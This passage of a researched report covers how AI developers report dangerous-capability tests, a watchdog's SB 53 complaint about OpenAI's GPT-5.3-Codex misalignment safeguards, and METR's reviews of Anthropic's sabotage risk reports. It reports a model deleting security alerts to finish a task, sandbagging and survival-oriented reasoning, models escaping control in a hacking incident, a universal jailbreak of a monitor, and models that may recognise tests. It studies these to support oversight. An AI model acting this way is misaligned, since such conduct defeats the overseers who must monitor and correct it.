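Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and meeting its fuller requirement earns a whole point. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by an AI model, so no more than 23 can apply to a single test.

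Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to each biology and chemistry benchmark in the three reports. For most tests, two of the three analysts independently judged every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, voting when they couldn't reach consensus, with the majority deciding. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. For lack of time, only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report, though all three discussed it afterwards. A second independent assessment would have been especially useful for that report because it was rated worst.

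Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly, and eight of those fully, in at least one report. This count is generous because a criterion qualified if any of the three companies had met it for any one test. Results for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for the protocol questions but only 8 of 22 for the long written ones. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

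The gap between the best practice and the usual practice suggests that companies could have improved their reports with little effort by copying each other. For the virology exam, all three companies could have given both margins of error and human scores, but Google left out the human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the margins of error.

Omissions matter less when readers can fill them in from other sources. STREAM counts only what is in the report itself, so Google lost credit for leaving out human scores that other researchers had already published. Reed and colleagues looked up those scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the six exams and might have equalled them on the others. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favour, because the experts had taken a harder version of the exam. Still, the comparisons provide some of what Stein-Perlman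 wanted to know, and suggest that Google could not have cleared the model by arguing that it knew less than an expert.

No report met the remaining seven criteria, and readers cannot fill those gaps in the same way, because only the developer knows what prompts it used or what would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues emphasized example questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear account of what evidence would have falsified the company's conclusion.

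The first of these gaps affected Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons. The company said they covered specific steps in making a weapon but gave no example. Readers could not tell whether the answers were isolated facts or plans that required reasoning, so it was hard to know what it meant for a model to beat an expert on them.

The companies came closer to meeting the falsification criterion than the result suggests. OpenAI uses internal "indicative thresholds" to decide when a model may have reached a capability level, and Anthropic published thresholds for separate tests, but neither explained how it would combine the results. A reader of Anthropic's report cannot tell, for instance, whether crossing the thresholds on two of six tests would be enough to conclude that a model had reached a capability level. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of what they want, in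 which a company states before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability and that a higher score would require further tests.

Reed and colleagues acknowledged that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They therefore asked companies only to indicate publicly, in advance, what evidence would point to a substantially higher risk. Companies could still revise their view later. By doing this, companies would also have answered most of Stein-Perlman's criticism.

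The three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so they did not knowingly break its rules. The audit also covered only part of the evidence behind the companies' decisions. The first version of STREAM does not cover uplift trials or red-teaming, which were central to Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4, and Reed and colleagues did not score the open-ended questions that Google's biology finding relied on. A low score therefore shows that a company described its benchmarks poorly, but does not measure the quality of its other evidence.

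### How the format hid an improvement

A seemingly minor detail, such as the format of the virology exam, can change what readers conclude. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer to each question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

SecureBio, which designed the exam, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, so that a better model would no longer score higher.

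| | o1 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| All correct answers | 35% | 44% | 22% |

The harder version also widens o3's lead over people, from about one and a half times the human average score to about twice. The comparison is approximate, since OpenAI used an early edition with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. OpenAI stated which format it had used but did not warn readers that the format might hide a difference. It had explained a similar choice well for its protocol questions, which it had made harder by removing the multiple-choice answers.

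OpenAI thought o3 was close enough to the High threshold that a small gain in ability could put it over. The method OpenAI chose showed no gain on this exam.

### Reasons to withhold the details

Companies have real reasons not to publish everything about these tests. Someone can learn what to try from a question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Even without instructions, a report that a model is especially helpful with one particular step could draw attention to that step. Details of elicitation might help people who want to misuse the model and may also be commercially valuable.

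Publishing a test's questions and answers can also ruin the test, because later models may learn them in training and score well from memory. OpenAI warned of this risk for its protocol questions, which it had adapted from a published set. It had never published its questions on practical know-how, so it could be more confident in those results.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, has tried to sort information by how widely companies should share it. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels. The public would get the main findings, the results of public benchmarks and the limitations of each study. Trusted networks would also get fully specified threat scenarios, in-depth methods and detailed interpretation of the results. A model's specific weaknesses and unpublished test questions would remain private.

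This protects dangerous information, but it could keep the most useful evidence from the public. An explanation of why a company thinks a score of 59% is safe would probably count as detailed interpretation, even if nothing in it could help someone build a weapon. The Forum lets companies move information between levels depending on the results, so they would have some freedom to publish more.

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI accepted that the trade-offs were difficult but doubted that safety explained all the gaps. Disclosing the possible range of scores on Anthropic's uplift trial, for example, seems harmless, as does disclosing who carried out the red-teaming. They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little or to report less than they find, because evidence of danger brings extra costs and delays. On several important points, outsiders could do little more than trust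 the companies, even those that had published the most.

STREAM offers two ways around the problem. The simpler one is to publish a single example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI had done in a 2024 study. Readers can still see how difficult the question is and what kind of answer it requires, and publishing one example does little to spoil a test with hundreds of questions.

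The other is third-party attestation, in which the company gives the sensitive details to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, and prints that organisation's statement about them in its report. McCaslin and colleagues do not penalise a company for withholding information in this way. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues suggest that the independent organisation could publicly confirm that the company had followed good practice.

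Anthropic had shared its full assessment of Claude Opus 4 with government institutes but published no verdict from them, so readers learned only that somebody else had seen the evidence. Attestation also works only if the outsider has enough time to examine the material and is free to criticise it in public. Readers gain little if a company can choose a friendly organisation or edit that organisation's statement.

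### Whether the tests measure the danger

A company could satisfy every STREAM criterion and still have poor evidence. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that the checklist is for judging reporting and that nobody should use it directly to decide whether a model is safe. A report can score well if it describes a bad test clearly enough for readers to see that it is bad. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which introduces another system for documenting AI tests, warns that companies might present a high score for completeness as if it showed that the tests were rigorous.

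Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers and found that the most common biology tests were public question sets, which models had quickly mastered, so most of these tests could no longer help show that a model lacked dangerous capabilities.

The auditors thought the virology exam was the most informative of the three most common question sets, because it was designed to test knowledge that people usually gain in the laboratory. Many of the questions in another set, on hazardous knowledge in general, reminded them of a science quiz. In the third set, models had to find errors inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

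None of these exams tests whether someone can do delicate work by hand or obtain a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention, which sceptics of the danger from AI often regard as the main obstacles. Ho and Berg thought the sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill, because expert virologists did not seem to rank it far above other difficulties. They also noted that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Trials of physical laboratory work would provide better evidence, but they could exaggerate the danger if participants were given equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if participants had much less time than an attacker would have.

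These doubts make it harder to say what a company should have concluded from a high score. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high thresholds were reasonable because tests leave out abilities that matter in real projects, such as long-term memory. That could justify clearing a model that had beaten the experts on an exam. But a company that relies on this argument should say so, and should name the harder test that would change its mind. Otherwise it can dismiss each high score as unrealistic and never have to act.

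### Reports since spring 2025

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 model report, although Reed and colleagues had called for more such comparisons. Without those scores, readers cannot tell by the same measure whether reporting improved. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, but they had not tested this.

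A report's length is an unreliable guide to how informative it is. According to the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's account of its biology tests for Claude 4 was 16 pages long and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro was three, but neither contained an example question or explained what combination of results would have reversed the decision. The November edition lists more useful details from a later Anthropic report, such as the tools the model could use in hacking tests and the number of computers in the simulated networks. STREAM calls for this kind of detail under elicitation, though its first version does not cover hacking.

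There is better evidence that outside testing expanded. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a wider range of tests and worked with a more varied group of outsiders. Some of those outsiders also publish details that a developer might leave out. SecureBio, for example, reported that it had tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. Readers of the 2025 reports often had to guess at such conditions.

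Publishing a full argument also gives critics more to examine. Barrett (2026) applied a formal review method to a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. The reviewers found important concerns despite having only limited contact with the company. This was possible because Google had set out its reasoning step by step, which it had not done for the biology finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

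The companies made less visible progress on saying what would change their minds. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still largely left open the question of which tests would be decisive. That may accurately reflect the state of the science, but readers still have much the same problem that Stein-Perlman described a year earlier.

Developers' precautionary determinations had meanwhile made evidence about safeguards more important to readers. GovAI's technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) shows that in August 2026 specialists were also still developing methods for reporting biological capability tests and comparing them between organisations. The group wants evaluators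 to distinguish between tests of a model, a complete product, its safeguards and the people who use it, because each supports a different conclusion.

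## GPT-5.3-Codex and the complaint under California law, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which the company called a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent in biology. Within five days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. If the group was right, OpenAI had probably also broken a California law that took effect in January. The Midas Project took OpenAI's determination as given and asked whether the company had then followed its policy, whereas the auditors of the 2025 model reports had asked whether companies' evidence supported their threshold determinations.

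### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI had written in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity soon. By December, it was planning as though each new model could reach that threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

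OpenAI classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking. A model could do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of the skills needed for such attacks.

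| Test | Skill | GPT-5.3-Codex's result |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | Consistency | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | Carrying out a complete attack | 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three evaluations. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High capability but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. It therefore concluded only that it could not rule out High capability.

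The margin may have been very small. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, the skill it associates with CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of those tasks three times each, for 102 attempts. The difference between 87% and 90% is therefore about three attempts, which chance could easily produce. The Cyber Range results are a better reason for treating the two models differently.

Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version, saw less of a change. Its *Model Evaluation* found the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex and described the High rating as a conservative choice. The best outside evidence on capability suggested that OpenAI had been cautious. The Midas Project did not dispute the rating.

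### The safeguards OpenAI announced

OpenAI listed several protections against people who might misuse the model:

- It trained the model to help with legitimate security work but to refuse harmful actions, such as creating malware or stealing credentials.
- It extended the two-stage monitoring and account bans it had used for biology in ChatGPT agent to cybersecurity, and could also send some risky requests to a less capable model.
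- People who often used the riskier security functions had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. The company offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

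UK AISI tested the second, slower stage of the monitoring and developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. The jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests supplied by OpenAI, with up to 200 tries at each request. In a separate campaign with earlier Codex models, OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks, or about 230 hours each. OpenAI concluded from its testers' results that getting past the monitor took a great deal of effort. UK AISI's 10 hours are a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do, and OpenAI noticed that its more skilled testers succeeded faster. OpenAI released the model without fixing the six jailbreaks, arguing that its other safeguards would limit the harm.

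All these measures are meant to stop users from causing harm with the model. The Midas Project was concerned with safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

### How SB 53 made the framework enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the first US law to regulate the developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that major AI companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law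 also prohibits misleading statements about their compliance, and penalties could run into millions of dollars.

The company still largely decides what to promise. In 2025, it risked embarrassment if it broke a commitment about how it would monitor its models. Since January 2026, it has also risked a fine. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the law required very little, since a company could "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed, provided it did not violate the plan or lie about it.

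*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, explains the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to verify what the companies say. Lawmakers also wanted to learn more about the risks before settling on stricter rules.

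### The Midas Project's argument

As Nolan reported it, the complaint rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for a model with High capability in cybersecurity.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before it released the model.
4. OpenAI therefore failed to follow its framework, as SB 53 required it to do.

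The third premise is the least controversial, because OpenAI came close to conceding it. In the system card, OpenAI described a system that monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which OpenAI must show that its protections are sufficient. It said it was speeding up work on better protections.

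OpenAI disputed the first premise. It could instead have challenged the second by arguing that it had never found the model to be High. The framework gives this argument some support, because it requires safeguards for models that *reach* a threshold but requires OpenAI only to start work on safeguards for models that seem likely to reach one. However, OpenAI had applied its other safeguards for High models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Goldman reported.

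### The disputed wording

OpenAI sets out its rules for High cyber capability in one row of a table with separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards.

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking |
| Associated risk | Automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could also undermine the company's control of every other risk |
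| Safeguards | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" |

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous" about whether every model with High cyber capability needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a cyberattack.

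The text supports the Midas Project's reading. The condition about autonomy is in the column that describes the risk, while the requirement in the safeguards column is unconditional. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. An uninvolved reader had interpreted the text the same way in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity was "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment" and did not mention autonomy as a condition.

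A second table in the framework also counts against OpenAI's reading. It requires OpenAI to produce a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in *any* category. If the cyber requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that general rule. It would still add something, because the second table lists "potential" responses for categories that OpenAI is still researching, and it requires a report rather than safeguards before internal use.

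OpenAI's better argument rests on the framework's purpose. Under the framework, staff choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a harm could happen. The only misalignment risk in the cyber row involves a model with long-range autonomy, so the safeguards would serve little purpose for a model without it. OpenAI may well have intended this from the start. But, as the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI wrote the rule and could have corrected the wording before the release. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, a duty to follow its published framework gives the public little protection.

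The wording also matters less than it first seems, because on either reading OpenAI's position depended on what it knew about the model's autonomy. The framework's appendix lists several ways to meet the standard against misalignment, including establishing that the model lacks autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore have satisfied the rule without any new safeguards by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act on its own for long enough to cause severe harm. On OpenAI's reading, the rule did not apply if the model lacked that ability.

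### The evidence about autonomy

The appendix suggests establishing a lack of autonomy through tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously", but OpenAI wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It named one, TerminalBench, but did not give the model's score or say what score would have worried it. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on the substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

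OpenAI had applied two different standards of proof. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not tell whether it did, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model could automate a complete cyberattack, and the framework uses a cyberattack as its example of what a model with long-range autonomy could carry out. A model might still have High cyber capability without such autonomy, for instance if it was good at finding vulnerabilities but could not run an attack, or if it could not deceive people when an attack required that. OpenAI did not make that argument in the card.

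The outside tests gave mixed evidence. Irregular's tests are the best evidence for OpenAI. The model completed none of the scenarios in a set of multi-stage attacks. It found plausible ways in, but could not keep its reasoning coherent from stage to stage or adapt when an early assumption was wrong. In Irregular's tests, it also often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.

CAISI saw more persistence, finding that the model kept making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours and was still producing new results after processing 50 million or more words and word fragments. OpenAI's own tests also showed unusual persistence. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model set off alerts that should have stopped it. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the loophole,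 the model tried similar methods without success. The scenario had asked it to evade defences, so this is not evidence of misalignment, but the framework addresses models that could get past monitoring, and this model did. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results as a whole suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely took covert action but sometimes underperformed on purpose, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. On sabotage tests, its average best-of-ten score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo had told the model to sabotage another model in these short tasks, so the scores do not show that it would do so unprompted or escape detection. Apollo still warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on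 what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and Irregular's results are a serious reason to doubt it. The Midas Project offered indirect evidence, pointing out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But the group needed to show only that OpenAI had not demonstrated that the model lacked this autonomy, and OpenAI had largely admitted this when it described the state of its tests.

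The Midas Project could build almost its whole case from two documents that OpenAI had published, without any access to the model. It only had to compare a rule with OpenAI's account of its own conduct, whereas the critics of Claude Opus 4 and o3 had needed to know what test scores meant. Public documents could not settle the rest of the dispute, because the group had no way to learn how the model had scored on the substitute tests, how the Safety Advisory Group had reasoned or how many of OpenAI's staff were using the model. The number of staff matters because the disputed rule concerns large-scale *internal* use, so the public release that prompted the complaint did not in itself trigger the rule. OpenAI reported that it monitored all internal use of Codex with standard tools, which suggests wide use, but it gave no figures.

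The complaint also depended heavily on what OpenAI had disclosed. If the company had omitted its few paragraphs on internal deployment from the card, critics would not have known that it considered its monitoring inadequate or its autonomy tests weak. SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to misdescribe such weaknesses, but companies could also see from the dispute that volunteering a weakness can help someone accuse them of breaking the law.

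### What happened to the safeguards and the wording

The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity, and an unreleased, more capable model. Nolan (2026) wrote that the models had reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston argued that OpenAI's February defence no longer worked, because the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's condition was met by the summer, but it involved later models, so it does not show that the company was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

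In August, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing, for misalignment and risky actions. The monitors read the model's reasoning and could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. This addressed the main weakness OpenAI had admitted in February, that its monitoring worked only after the fact. It does not establish how often the monitors catch dangerous actions, which the framework suggests measuring by having testers train or imitate a hostile agent.

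The wording of the Preparedness Framework has changed less than the practice. OpenAI promised in February to clarify the wording in future versions, but it had not replaced the April 2025 version by late 2026. Anyone making a similar complaint now would probably have to start with OpenAI's separate document on its legal duties. This may be why Nolan called the framework binding under California law in February and a voluntary commitment in July.

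### Enforcement in California

In February, the California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

Attorney General Rob Bonta did open an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department was monitoring more broadly whether AI companies complied with state law.

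On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI on grounds of public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He is seeking money and a court order against further unsafe testing. He alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

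The suit does not seem to test the Midas Project's argument. Neither Barmann nor Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. But the central allegation is close to the February complaint. According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state sued after an attack on another company, under general laws that do not depend on what OpenAI promised in its framework.

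Unlike the Midas Project, Bonta could demand internal documents, but he says this has not helped much so far. Johnson quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The court has not ruled on this allegation. If it is accurate, the state had received little more about OpenAI's testing than a watchdog could find online.

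The Carnegie report treats the verification part of SB 53 as unfinished. California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report also calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so California's choices will have effects elsewhere.

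OpenAI was open to this complaint because its framework contained a specific requirement about misalignment. If a company had promised only to take "appropriate measures," it would be much harder to show that it had broken that promise. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises therefore also gives them a reason to make vaguer ones, unless California requires a minimum level of detail.

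## Evaluators who publish under their own names: METR and SecureBio

When Deloitte's experts tested Claude Opus 4, the public learned their findings from three sentences that Anthropic wrote. A developer that summarises an outsider's work in its model report chooses which findings to include, how to word them and when to publish them. Outsiders who publish their own reports make those choices themselves. The developer's account and the outsider's can differ greatly. OpenAI reported that FAR.AI had found partial vulnerabilities in GPT-5's safeguards, while FAR.AI wrote that it had fully bypassed the real-time ones.

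An evaluator that publishes separately still has only partial control. The developer decides which models and documents the evaluator may see, and the contract between them may let the developer remove passages or stop publication. METR and SecureBio have described the terms they worked under, so readers can judge how freely they wrote.

### METR's review of the Opus 4 sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the danger that Claude Opus 4 might act against the people using it, along with a review by METR. Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 was below its ASL-4 threshold for AI research, so it did not need the report to comply with its policy (Anthropic, 2025). The company wrote it to practice arguing that a highly capable model was still safe to use, which it would need to do when later models crossed the threshold.

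Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A model might, for example, hide a flaw in Anthropic's code that a later, more dangerous model could exploit. The company concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, and based this on three claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
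- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and explained why Opus 4 added little risk through each.

Test scores can support the first claim, but they provide much less evidence about the other two. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) therefore examined the whole argument. For each main claim, METR assessed whether Anthropic had provided enough information and reasoned soundly, and said whether it agreed. METR read the unredacted report, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and internal evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below the ASL-4 threshold. It also had permission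 to ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and one of them turned out to be doubtful. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training penalises the model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may stop mentioning it without behaving any better, which makes the written reasoning a poor warning sign. Anthropic first indicated that it had put a negligible amount of this kind of pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report to correct the error, which nobody could have found from the public documents.

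Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, in case the answers were misleading, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That person's account broadly matched Anthropic's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It needed those estimates to judge how far the model's abilities might have advanced.

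METR agreed that the risk was low and accepted Anthropic's conclusion about all nine routes to catastrophe. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic thought that Opus 4 could not carry out a deceptive strategy without giving itself away in its written reasoning. METR replied that simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in writing. For instance, training could teach a model to recognise tests and behave well in them without mentioning it. That would make Anthropic's alignment tests, on which its third claim relied heavily, much less informative. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with its predecessors.

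METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how difficult some forms of sabotage would be. The skill needed to poison training data, for example, might depend heavily on how strict a company's controls are. METR wanted Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would change the conclusion. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint about that spring's model reports.

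An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the published version lists only 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR disclosed the earlier totals, which lets readers see that the review changed the report.

### Redactions and the internal review

Anthropic redacted the public report to remove technical details about how it filtered training data and trained its models, how successive models differed, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR saw all the redacted text and judged that the company had good reasons to withhold it, either to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred.

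The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned the differences between models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had shared about those differences. This is close to the third-party attestation that the STREAM checklist recommends.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with METR's review and a second one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Like METR, they accepted the report's conclusion but criticised parts of its argument and evidence. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. METR's review is more valuable as a check on Anthropic because its staff do not work for the company. A nondisclosure agreement did require METR to submit its text to Anthropic before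 publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and finished more than two months later, when Opus 4 had been on sale for five months. By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover, and had seen warning signs that both models could detect when they were being tested. These signs made METR's main worry more pressing for the two newer models.

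### Ruling out Opus 4.6 with a staff survey

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk arguments in the first half of 2026. In March it published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, after reading five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development.

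Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. By then the model had mastered most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had asked four people about Opus 4 the year before.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. On the most important question, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic would have counted every answer as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

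Five employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but correspondence with Anthropic showed that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short of it. METR thought the accurate description was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one had not answered the question. Anthropic was expected to correct its statement in its public report.

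The follow-up could also have biased the results, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, and anyone who had underestimated the model didn't get a similar chance to reconsider. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title and introduction also said that Anthropic would use it to decide about ASL-4, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people could accurately judge how much AI affected their work, based on its own trials of how AI affected programmers' productivity.

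In its summary, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. If Anthropic had accurately stated in a model report only that METR agreed the risk was very low, readers would not have learned that METR considered the company's evidence inadequate.

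The evidence that persuaded METR could not have fully supported the original decision either, because a developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before anyone has months of experience with it. METR's review also didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review appeared.

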